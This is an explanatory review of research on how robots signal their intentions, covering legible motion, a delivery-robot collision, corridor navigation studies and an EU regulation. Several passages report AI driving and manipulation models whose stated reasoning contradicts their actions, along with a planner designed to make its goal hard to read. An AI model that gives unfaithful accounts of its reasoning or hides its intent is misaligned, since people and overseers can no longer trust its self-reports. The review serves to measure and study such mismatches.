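# Making robots show their intentions and report truthfully on themselves

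## What it means for a robot to be readable and truthful

Robots that work among people give cues about what they will do next, even if nobody designed them to. An arm that starts to move left suggests a target on the left, and a delivery robot that stops at a kerb seems to be waiting. Researchers in human-robot interaction try to make these cues easier to read by shaping the robot's movement or by adding lights, text and speech. A robot can be readable without being truthful, or the reverse. Newer research tests truthfulness by comparing the sentences that some robots and self-driving cars now produce about their plans and reasons with what the machines do.

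On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he collided with a Serve Robotics food delivery robot. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked, and Chaney ran into it while accelerating to get around it. "The way that it moved just seemed really intentional," he said. The company said that its safety system, which is supposed to predict where pedestrians are heading and let them through, had instead put the robot in his way. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the robot stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way."

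A robot's *actual intent* is what it will do or the outcome it is working towards. According to the company, that outcome was letting Chaney pass. Its *expressed intent* is what its movement, signals or words indicate it will do. A robot that crosses the pavement whenever someone changes course appears to be about to block them. A person's belief about the robot's intent is distinct from both, and Chaney thought the robot was cutting him off on purpose. He was a *bystander*, someone near a robot who neither runs it nor has any training with it, so he could judge its intent only from its movement.

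Sometimes the person forms no belief at all. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of an urban robot, found that most passers-by did not notice the robot, and that an animated flag pole did not draw significantly more attention to it.

### Misread signals and false signals

A person can misread a signal that is true. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a study that filmed cleaning robots among passengers at a European airport, discusses the "halting problem", which earlier work had described in self-driving cars. When a car stops, nobody else can tell whether it is giving way. Sometimes it seems to wait for another car and then sets off just as the other driver does, and the two end up in a stand-off. Even when the car really is yielding, the driver opposite can take the stop for a breakdown.

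A person can also correctly understand a signal that is false. The clearest cases come from *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Some of these models generate text before acting, usually about what is in the scene and how to respond. This text is called *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought in the literature. It is one form of *self-report*, which is any statement a robot makes about its own state, plan, reasons or abilities. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into street scenes and ran driving models on them. In a scene with an added cyclist, one model's stated reasoning was that it should slow down, but it then planned a trajectory that sped up. A passenger who read that text would have understood it and wrongly expected the car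 to slow down.

Chaney's collision probably belongs with the false signals. He read the swerves the way most people would.

Researchers check whether people misread a robot's signal by showing it to them and asking what it means. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, did this with *explicit signals*, which are lights, text, sounds, spoken phrases or displays that designers add to a robot to tell people something. To announce a left turn, their wheeled robot either ran a yellow light along an LED strip or carried a small humanoid that turned its head, pointed and spoke. A hundred people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum then chose what they thought the robot had communicated from a fixed set of answers, such as "announced to turn" or "operated normally". An answer was correct if it matched the message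 the designers intended. In the museum an experimenter controlled the robot remotely, so the scores did not depend on what the robot's own software was about to do, and a robot that announced a left turn and then went right could have scored just as well.

Researchers can catch a false signal without an audience by comparing the signal with the robot's movement. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched a simulated robot arm's stated reasoning for words about grasping and releasing, then read the gripper's width from the simulator. They counted an intention as followed if the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction during the next burst of movement, as contradicted if they moved that far the other way, and as unchanged otherwise. The *agreement rate* is the share of stated intentions that are followed. A robot could reach a perfect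 rate with text that no bystander would understand, so this comparison can't replace the questionnaire.

### Robots with a stored goal

To compare a robot's signal with the truth, someone must be able to find out what the robot was going to do. This is easy with a classical motion planner, which receives a goal, computes a path to it, and stores the goal in memory where anyone with access can read it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had a robot arm fetch cups for tea orders while each of 18 participants gathered the matching ingredients. The experimenters knew which of the four cups was the goal of each reach, so they could time how long a participant took to work it out.

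Two standard terms for movement apply here. *Predictable motion* is what a watcher who knows the goal would expect. *Legible motion* lets a watcher who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. In the tea task, the predictable reach went efficiently to the cup, but this left the target unclear early on when two cups stood close together. The legible reach exaggerated its curve to the right to show that the right-hand cup was the target, which made it a little less efficient and less expected. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, add that a robot's goal can be obvious while its motion remains hard to predict, for instance because it jitters or replans abruptly.

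Their formulas for predictability and legibility both include the robot's actual goal, so neither quantity is defined without one. Predictability is how probable the watcher would find the whole trajectory given that goal, and legibility is how much probability the watcher assigns to that goal as the motion unfolds.

### Learned policies that store none

A typical vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements, without explicitly recording its goal, such as which cup to pick up. The instruction is the obvious substitute, since a robot told to pick up the soup presumably has the soup as its goal.

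This is unsafe. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, they tested two vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The arm went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, depending on the model, and for the newly requested object in 0.5 to 13 per cent. On real robots, the two vision-language-action models picked up the old object in 74.2 and 90.8 per cent of trials, and the requested one in 5.8 and 3.3 per cent, respectively. A likely reason is that many robot datasets repeatedly pair each scene with one task, so a model can learn to infer the task from the scene.

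These models do process language. On one set of simulated tasks, LIBERO-Goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the success rate of one model, π0.5, from 98 to 11.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, and the probes recovered the newly named object with high accuracy even though the arm went to the other one.

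A robot's behaviour seems a better guide to its intent than the target encoded in its network. An engineer can read out that target much as one reads a goal out of a planner, but a planner's goal counts as its intent because it determines where the arm ends up, and the encoded target mostly does not. For a policy with no stored goal, actual intent is whatever its movements steer towards, even if nobody asked for it.

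The instruction given to a robot is sometimes a good guide to its goal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 simulated episodes with a policy named OpenVLA-OFT. In one group of tasks, a single scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction could specify which to pursue, and the policy followed it. In another group, the layout was enough to identify the task, and the policy ignored a swapped instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that the same policy's performance on a set of object-handling tasks hardly changed when the instruction was blanked out. Whether the instruction reveals the robot's goal therefore depends on what else in the scene predicts the task, which a bystander has no way of knowing.

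### Three stand-ins for actual intent

Researchers check a robot's signals against its planner's goal, the action it executes, or its behaviour under changed conditions, and the choice affects what a result means.

The most direct way to identify a robot's intention is to look at its planner's goal, if it has one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a formal definition that needs no access to memory. It defines an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed to reach. The agent has that intention if, from every starting state, its policy gives the highest achievable probability of reaching those states. The definition assumes an optimal agent with perfect knowledge of its environment. Taken literally, it implies that an arm that reaches a cup nine times in ten doesn't intend to reach it if ten in ten was possible, so it fits learned policies poorly. A goal can also be the wrong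 thing to look at. The Serve robot's system was designed to yield, but what mattered to Chaney was where the robot was about to be.

Any robot's executed actions can be observed, and Karnik and colleagues measured them at the gripper. But observing an action doesn't establish its purpose. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. Timing also matters, because a gripper that closes just after the measured burst of movement counts as unchanged, even though the arm eventually did what its text announced.

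An agent's behaviour under changed conditions is better evidence of its purpose. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

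The same reasoning applies to robots. If a car is slowing for a pedestrian, it should drive on when the pedestrian isn't there. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, erased objects from camera frames and ran driving models again on the edited scenes. This is laborious. They had to discard scenes where traces of the object survived, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights, and nobody can rerun a moment on a real street. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test matches the agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility, but these are strong assumptions for a neural network. They also say that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted.

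### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Stated reasons are harder to check than stated plans because they are claims about causes. Manalu and colleagues describe a driving model that outputs an explanation that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. They call this a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. A car that slows at every crossing, with or without a pedestrian, would break both promises even though it slowed down as stated.

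Stated reasoning is *faithful* when it reflects the process that produces the action. Foutter and colleagues distinguish this from *functional* reasoning, which improves performance. Their training experiments suggest that good performance should not be treated as evidence of faithfulness. They trained several driving planners from the same starting point and scored them on German roads the planners had not seen. The planner rewarded only for accurate trajectories had the smallest average error, 4.17, but an AI judge rated only 43.4 per cent of its outputs as consistent from scene description through to movement. A planner with an added reward for consistency reached 61.4 per cent, with a slightly larger error of 4.32.

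Foutter and colleagues make clear that consistent reasoning is not necessarily faithful. A model could compute its movement without using its written reasoning and still write reasoning that fits, which would make that reasoning an after-the-fact rationalization. Consistency checks can expose some unfaithful reasoning but can't show that the rest is faithful. Stronger evidence requires an *intervention test*, in which a researcher changes, for example, "lane keeping" to "turn right" in the model's reasoning and checks whether the planned path turns right.

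### Inaccurate and deceptive

In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, a robot arm reported in text that it was grasping a box of cream cheese while it was still approaching the box. The report was inaccurate, like a reading from a broken fuel gauge. *Deceptive* is best kept for signals that a robot produces *because* they mislead, and nothing in the example suggests that this was one.

People near robots do not reliably make this distinction. Dragan and colleagues included a third kind of movement in their tea study, purely functional motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions without regard to how it looks. The arm could seem headed for the left-hand cup until the very end. Some participants thought it was trying to deceive them, much as Chaney thought the delivery robot meant to block him. But the planner was searching for any collision-free path and held no model of the watcher.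 Ward and colleagues' definition gives a way to put the point: had the participants been certain to guess wrong anyway, the planner would have produced the same twisting path, so the confusion was a side effect. (If anyone wanted the confusion it was the experimenters, who picked the least legible path from a small set.)

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents a planner that uses a mathematical model of how observers infer its goal to make its motion easy or hard for particular observers to read. When it makes the motion hard to read, it chooses the path partly because the path leaves the observer uncertain. Hiding a goal does not go as far as suggesting a false one. But to tell whether a robot misled someone by accident or on purpose, we need evidence about why it produced the signal, and neither a questionnaire nor a comparison of the signal with the robot's movement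 provides that.

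## Choosing which intention to show, and to whom

A robot usually has several intentions at once, and a designer has to decide which of them people should see. For example, a hospital robot carrying linen down a corridor may intend to pass an approaching nurse on one side, turn left at the junction and go on to the laundry. It also has a current state, such as waiting for a lift, and limits to its abilities, such as being unable to open a door. The robot has only one body to show all this with, and several of these things can matter within the same few seconds.

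One way to choose is to ask what each person could do with the information. An operator can redirect the robot or go and rescue it, so its destination and current state are useful to them. A co-worker who shares a task with the robot needs to know the goal of its present movement. In the tea study by Dragan and colleagues, participants could gather the right ingredients as soon as they knew which cup the arm was reaching for. The nurse has to pick a side within a couple of seconds, and knowing that the linen is going to the laundry does little to help her.

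A robot's next manoeuvre matters to anyone whose path it will cross, which is why drivers signal their turns and not their destinations. The robot's current state matters to bystanders mainly when it has stopped and they can't tell whether it is giving way, as in the "halting problem".

The limits of a robot's abilities rarely change, so an operator can learn them once, from training or a manual. A bystander has had neither, and some of the limits that matter most to bystanders are hard to show. If a robot fails to detect someone behind it, it can't warn that person, so the best its designer can do is put a permanent notice on it.

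Most of these pairings are common sense rather than experimental results. The one about bystanders and destinations has had a direct test.

### Five controllers in one corridor

Much of the earlier research on legible navigation tried to make the robot's destination clear as early as possible. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, suspected that people in a corridor care less about where a robot is going than about how it will get past them. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers, with an easel at each end. Forty-five people from a university, 22 years old on average, played factory workers on an inspection round. In each trial they walked back and forth between the easels to place six coloured stickers. A wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, always drove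 the other way, so they met it head-on at every crossing. Its top speed was 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of their walking pace.

Each participant did five trials of about 80 seconds, each with a different controller, and filled in a questionnaire after each trial. All the controllers used model predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly simulates many short paths, scores them and acts on the result. This robot compared 250 paths, each three seconds long, and updated its plan 20 times a second. It assumed the person would keep walking at their current velocity. The controllers differed in how they represented and conveyed the robot's intent, though the researchers also tuned each one separately.

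The baseline controller only made progress along the corridor and avoided collisions, without any signalling. The destination controller added a reward for movement that made the end the robot was heading for seem its most likely goal. The efficient path to that end was already the clearest sign of it, so legible and predictable motion were the same here, and the robot drove more or less straight.

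The other three controllers signalled a passing side. The fixed-side controller randomly chose an imaginary target to the left or right of the corridor's end and aimed at it for the whole encounter. The adaptive-side controller used the same targets, but estimated which side the person was heading for and took the other. Social Momentum, which Mavrogiannis and other colleagues had developed earlier, uses no imaginary targets. It calculates the angular momentum of the robot and the person as a pair. The sign of this quantity depends on the side on which they are about to pass each other, and its size reflects how clear that is. The robot then favours movements that make the emerging side clearer.

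The researchers tracked participants' movement and calculated their average acceleration, which rises when people keep having to change speed, and their unnecessary turning per metre. The questionnaire used nine-point scales for competence and discomfort, 21-point scales for workload, and two seven-point items for the risk of collision and the clarity of the robot's intent.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict settled before closest point (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
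|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Participants rated the two controllers that adapted to them as the most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66, both significantly higher than the other three. The destination controller scored lowest, at 4.62, but not significantly lower than the controller that signalled nothing. Participants also found it more frustrating, and more mentally and physically demanding, to walk past the robot when it used the destination controller than when it used either adaptive one.

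Their movement followed much the same pattern. Acceleration was highest with the destination controller, and they walked significantly more smoothly with each of the three passing-side controllers than with the destination controller or no signalling. The amount of unnecessary turning did not differ.

The destination controller probably failed because it signalled that the robot was going to the other end of the corridor, which every participant knew after one or two crossings. Its reward also favoured staying in the middle of the corridor, where the robot was most likely to be in the way. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and "took the same path I was moving." The estimates in the last column of the table support these complaints. They separate the reduction in conflict that came from the robot changing its velocity from the reduction that came from the person changing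 theirs, and the robot's contribution was significantly smaller with the destination controller than when it signalled nothing.

This also makes the result harder to interpret, because the adaptive controllers not only signalled a side but also got out of people's way, and participants may simply have liked that. One participant praised the adaptive-side controller for "giving me space." Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that signalling and accommodation are intertwined in these two controllers.

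The fixed-side controller comes closest to separating the two, because it committed to a side early without considering where the person was going. People walked more smoothly with it than with the robot that didn't signal, but both robots scored 5.05 for competence, and some participants found the fixed-side robot "aimless." Committing to a side seems to have helped people get past, while adapting to them seems to have improved their opinion of the robot. The comparison is imperfect, since the fixed-side robot also did slightly more of the avoiding than the one that didn't signal.

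Local custom is a less likely explanation for the smoother walking. People preferred one side, and 69 per cent of all encounters ended on it. Encounters followed the custom most often with the destination controller (81 per cent) and with no signalling (76 per cent), because the robot left the choice of side to the person. With the fixed-side controller, they followed it only about half the time, but walking was still smoother.

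### Whether anyone read the intention

One of the seven-point items asked participants whether they could tell "where the robot wants to go" quickly and accurately, which is close to the definition of legible motion. Answers to it did not differ significantly between any of the five controllers. If the passing-side robots did better because people could read them better, these answers should have differed.

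The item's wording may explain this result. "Where the robot wants to go" most naturally means its destination, which was obvious whichever controller was running. A participant could agree fully with the statement without knowing on which side the robot would pass. A single seven-point item answered by 45 people could also miss a small difference.

The passing-side robots may have been easier to pass because they moved over, whether or not anyone understood what they were doing, and this could explain the whole pattern. When someone steps aside, people often walk past without thinking about that person's plans.

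Goyal and colleagues also used the recorded paths for a measure that did not rely on the questionnaire. At each moment of an encounter, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. They then found the earliest moment from which that predicted distance stayed at 0.8 metres or more until the two were closest. That moment came 1.63 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum and 0.08 seconds before it with the destination controller. The researchers take an earlier moment as a sign that the person had worked out sooner which side the robot would pass on.

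The calculation does not fully support that reading, because the predicted distance depends on both velocities. A robot that veers early will increase the distance even if the person walks straight on and notices nothing. The measure shows that the passing-side controllers settled encounters sooner, but it does not show that people inferred anything. The researchers also chose the measure after the questionnaire item had shown no difference, and they label the analysis exploratory.

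The study is therefore good evidence about which movement makes a robot easier to pass in a corridor, but weak evidence about whether people read its intention. That difference may not matter to a designer whose robot has room to move aside. It matters if the robot can't move over, for example because it is pulling a wide cart, since the person then has to avoid the robot and needs to know which side will be free. To test whether people can read the robot's intention, a researcher could stop an encounter partway, ask the person on which side the robot will pass, and compare the answer with what the robot's controller was about to do. Goyal and colleagues call for studies that directly measure how pedestrians infer a robot's intent.

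Adaptation also affects whether a signal stays true. The fixed-side robot has an intent before the encounter begins and keeps it. The adaptive robot may choose the left, then switch to the right because the person has drifted left. Its earlier lean to the left was accurate at the time, but a second later it would mislead anyone still relying on it. When the robot signals through movement, the switch itself corrects the signal because people can see the new path. A spoken "passing on your left" would need a second announcement to correct it.

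### Walkers who aren't paying attention

People in corridors also look at their phones. Goyal and colleagues include this in the robot's *observer model*, its mathematical model of how a watcher infers its goal, by means of one parameter, λ (lambda). The model gives each possible intention *g* a cost, *C*(*g*), which is higher the worse the robot's movement so far fits that intention. The watcher's belief in *g* is then

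P(*g*) = exp(−*C*(*g*)/λ) / Σ exp(−*C*(*g′*)/λ)

where the sum covers every intention the robot might have. A larger λ stands for a less attentive watcher. Suppose that there are two passing sides and that the robot's movement fits the left better, with a cost lower by 1. A watcher with a λ of 0.2 is 99 per cent sure that the robot will pass on the left. With a λ of 1 this falls to 73 per cent, and with a λ of 10 to 52 per cent, which is hardly better than a guess.

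As λ goes to infinity, the watcher assigns the same probability to every intention, 50 per cent each in this example, however the robot moves. As λ approaches zero, the watcher becomes certain of the intention with the lowest cost, which may be the wrong one. If the robot swerves around a bag on the floor and its movement briefly fits the wrong side better, a perfectly attentive watcher in this model will be certain of the wrong side.

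Only the ratio of cost to λ affects the belief. A robot can therefore offset a doubling of λ by exaggerating its movement enough to double the cost difference between the two sides. This suggests exaggerating more for distracted pedestrians, but it assumes that distraction blurs everything they see by the same amount. Someone reading a message may not see the robot at all for two seconds, then look up and see it clearly. They will have missed the start of the movement, the part that legible motion relies on most.

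In their second study, Goyal and colleagues gave another 45 people the same sticker task while distracting them. Participants listened through earbuds to a passage read at 90 words a minute, similar to an English listening test, and answered multiple-choice questions about it on a phone as they walked. Each person did three trials, one with the adaptive-side controller, one with Social Momentum and one with no signalling. For the undistracted comparison, the researchers reused the first study's data for these three controllers.

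People given the extra task reported about twice the mental demand of the undistracted group (8.58 against 4.14) and walked more slowly (0.96 metres per second against 1.11). The robot also accelerated harder around them, which suggests that it had to adjust more abruptly.

Distracted participants' ratings no longer differed significantly between the three controllers on any subjective measure. Their average acceleration was still lower with both signalling controllers than with no signalling, though the difference was statistically significant only for Social Momentum. Encounters also settled earlier, 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum and 1.78 with the adaptive-side controller, compared with 0.81 with no signalling. In another exploratory analysis, the advantage of Social Momentum looked larger among people who walked faster, but the overall test for an effect of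 speed was not significant.

The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that distraction changed how the controllers compared on any measure. The gain in smoothness was similar in both groups. A questionnaire alone would have missed this benefit, which matters to anyone testing a robot. But if people walked more smoothly without noticing any difference between the robots, the result again fits the explanation that the robot simply moved over at least as well as the explanation that people read its intention.

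The test conditions were also easy. In a pilot, all five participants found the two tasks manageable together, and in the main study 91.1 per cent got a perfect score. Goyal and colleagues think the robot's low speed probably let people concentrate on the audio without fear of a collision. People who meet a delivery robot on a busy pavement may be more distracted and have less time.

The study tested distraction but not λ, the parameter meant to represent it. The researchers leave to future work the effects of different values of λ and robots that estimate it as they go. Social Momentum gave the only significant improvement in acceleration under distraction, but its reward is based on angular momentum rather than the watcher's estimated belief, so it does not include λ.

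### A legal duty to tell operators

From January 20, 2027, European Union law will partly settle who must be told what a robot is going to do. On that date, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex III sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines. Under point 1.1.6(g), manufacturers must, where relevant, adapt certain machines so that each gives its operators an understandable account of the actions it is planning, including the reasons for them.

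The Annex defines an operator as "the person or persons installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving machinery". A passer-by does none of these things, so the duty to communicate planned actions does not cover them. This omission seems deliberate, because the Annex has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, and point 1.1.6(g) does not use it. The same point requires these machines to respond "adequately and appropriately" to people in general, for example through words, gestures or body movement, but to communicate planned actions only to operators.

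A co-worker may or may not count as an operator. A nurse who sends the linen robot on an errand is presumably operating it, but a colleague who only shares the corridor with it is not. The participants in the hallway studies, who only had to get past the robot, would not have counted as operators either. The clause therefore guarantees an explanation to the people most likely to have a control screen and a manual, but not to people who can judge the robot's intentions only from its movement.

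If an operator can't check from the controls that the danger zones are empty, and the control system can't prevent the machine from starting while someone is inside, the machine must warn exposed persons by sound or light before it starts. They must then have time to leave or to stop it from starting. The machine must therefore show one intention, the intention to start, to anyone within reach. Manufacturers must also adapt their protection against dangerous contact, and against the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, to spaces that people and machines share without working together. Legible motion might be a sensible way to do this, but that requirement does not mention communication.

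The duty to communicate plans is also limited to machines with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning after delivery seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a vision-language-action model does if its manufacturer trains it once and then leaves it unchanged. The Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so it won't require ordinary self-driving cars to communicate their plans. A pavement delivery robot appears to meet the general definition of machinery, but robots that reached the EU market under the old directive before January 20, 2027 can remain on sale.

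For robots that the clause does cover, explaining "why" is the demanding part, because stated reasons are harder to check than stated plans. The clause requires communication that operators can understand, but it sets no test of whether the stated reason is the real one. If the state of the art puts some of the Annex's objectives out of reach, manufacturers must come as close to them as possible.

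The consolidated text of May 29, 2026 contains the clause in this form. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed Articles 8, 20 and 47 but not point 1.1.6(g). It also moved machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act so that AI in machines would be regulated through the rules for their own sector, according to a recital quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The amendment does not instruct the Commission to require that machines also communicate their planned actions to bystanders.

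## Shaping movement so that its goal can be read early

Signalling the destination was useless in the hallway study because everyone already knew it. But someone watching a robot arm reach towards two cups usually doesn't know which one it will take, and they can infer this from the shape of the movement before the hand arrives. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) sets out the standard method for planning such movement. An optimiser uses a model of the observer to search for the path that should let the watcher identify the right goal soonest.

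### The observer model

The model builds on what psychologists call the principle of rational action, which is that people, including infants, expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. If a hand moves straight toward the left of two cups, a watcher assumes that cup is the goal, because the movement would be an inefficient way to reach the other. Dragan and Srinivasa measure efficiency by a quantity such as path length, and assume that watchers expect the robot to keep it low.

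They derive the watcher's belief with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal *G*, given the path so far, is proportional to how likely that path would be if *G* were the goal, multiplied by the prior, which is how likely *G* seemed before the robot moved. To calculate how likely the path would be, the model takes all the paths from the start to *G* and works out what share of them, weighted by probability, begin the way this one did. A path's probability is proportional to exp(−cost), so each extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7. Since there are infinitely many ways to finish a path, the model approximates their total from the cheapest one, a shortcut called Laplace's method. The result is

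P(*G* | path so far) ∝ exp(−(*c* + *V*(*Q*, *G*))) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*)) × P(*G*)

Here *S* is the start, *Q* is the robot's present position and *c* is the cost so far. *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, *V*(*S*, *G*) is the lowest cost of getting from *S* to *G*, and P(*G*) is the prior probability of *G*. Dividing each goal's value by the total for all the goals makes the probabilities add to 1.

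With equal priors, the relative probabilities of the goals depend only on the detour for each, which is the cost of reaching *G* by way of *Q* minus the cost of going there directly. A goal is improbable if the path so far would be a long detour on the way to it. This is the formula from the hallway study with λ set to 1 and the detour as the cost of each intention.

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the goals are compared. In this model, the watcher's belief therefore depends on where the hand is now, not on how it got there.

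### A worked example

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for a cup on the right at (3, 4), with another cup on the left at (−3, 4). Both cups are 5 units away and have equal priors, and the cost function is path length. The table compares three ways of making the first 2 units of movement.

| First 2 units of movement | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
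|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the right cup, to (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.84 | 0.86 |
| Sideways, to (2, 0) | 1.12 | 3.40 | 0.91 |
| Straight up, to (0, 2) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

For the direct movement, exp(−0) is 1 for the right cup and exp(−1.84) is 0.16 for the left, so the probability of the right cup is 1 / (1 + 0.16), or 0.86. Moving sideways makes the path about 1.1 units longer than it needs to be. This is a less natural way to reach the right cup but a far less natural way to reach the left one, so the probability of the right cup rises to 0.91. Moving straight up also lengthens the path, but gives the watcher no information about which cup is the goal.

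A robot needs to judge whole paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the real goal, *R*, over the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(*R* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. The first moments then count most and the last ones hardly at all, because the goal is obvious once the hand is nearly there. If both paths take the same time at constant speed, the straight path to the right cup scores about 0.77, and the path that first goes sideways to (2, 0) scores about 0.83.

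A short reach needs more exaggeration than a long one to be equally clear. If everything in the example were half the size, the detours would also halve, and the direct movement would give the right cup a probability of only 0.71.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The optimiser starts with the most predictable path, which is a straight line if nothing is in the way. It calculates how shifting each point would change the legibility score, moves the points slightly to raise it, and repeats. Each change spreads smoothly to neighbouring points. The path gradually bulges away from the other cup, although nobody has programmed the robot to exaggerate.

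How far the path bulges depends on the scene. Cups close together need a wider curve. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a curve to either side would suggest an outer cup. The optimiser may move the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect if that makes the goals easier to tell apart.

The problem is that the optimiser keeps exaggerating the movement. In the worked example, moving 10 units sideways before turning would raise the probability of the right cup to 0.996, but the path to a cup 5 units away would be 18 units long. Dragan and Srinivasa use a different cost function, the sum of squared speeds along the path, and show that with two goals the robot can always improve the score by going further out.

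This happens because the model only compares the goals on its list. Moving 10 units sideways makes little sense as a way to fetch either cup, but it makes even less sense for the left one, so the model counts it as very strong evidence for the right. A person would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or doing something else.

In the example, the straight path becomes the clearest if the watcher has even a small doubt about whether the robot wants either cup. Suppose the watcher also considers "neither cup" and gives it a fixed weight of 0.1, on the scale where a path with no detour has a weight of 1. The watcher then gives the right cup a probability of 0.79 after the direct movement, 0.71 after the 2-unit sideways movement, and practically zero after the 10-unit one.

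Dragan and Srinivasa keep the original model but cap the path's cost at a value β. They call the paths under this cap a *trust region*, because they trust the model to describe real watchers there. They acknowledge that the cap does not fix the model itself.

*Generating Legible Motion* (2013) first tested the idea with videos of a dot moving to one of two goals. The dot's path had seven versions, labelled β = 0 (the straight path), 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The study recruited 320 people online and used the data from 297. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it as soon as they felt sure of the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came.

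Scores rose with β at first. Every version from β = 20 upwards was significantly more legible than the straight path, and the best was β = 40. Exaggerating further brought no more benefit but, contrary to Dragan and Srinivasa's prediction, did no significant harm. In the individual answers, they found that people who saw the most exaggerated path had either answered near the beginning or waited until the end. The score could not show whether the middle of the movement had confused them.

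A follow-up with 90 people tested this by showing the first half of the path, then asking for the goal and a confidence rating. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against it, was higher at β = 40 than at 0 or 320. The paper gives a p value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, but this must be a misprint, since the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. People who saw the β = 320 path also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the model leaves out. The evidence for this effect is stronger (p < 0.001).

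The best value of β in this test applies only to that scene and cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa say that how to choose the right limit is an open problem, and suggest learning it from each user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is.

### From videos to a shared task

The first experiment to test the observer model used three characters: a dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human whose head the researchers cropped out of the video so that viewers couldn't infer the goal from gaze. Each reached for one of two nearby objects, either directly or with an exaggerated curve. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Some watched a video and stopped it when they knew the goal. Others, who knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it.

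The exaggerated reaches were easier to read, averaging a score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct ones. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The direct reaches matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each case.

The legibility benefit was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who saw the human's curved reach usually guessed right, but took longer to commit to a guess. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence. If so, a humanlike character needs a tighter limit on exaggeration.

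The tea study was a more demanding test than watching a video because participants worked beside the robot. Dragan and colleagues had each of the 18 participants fill four orders with each type of movement. The third order was the main test, because two cups stood close together and the participant didn't know which one the arm would fetch. All the arm's movements took the same amount of time, so no type had the advantage of being faster.

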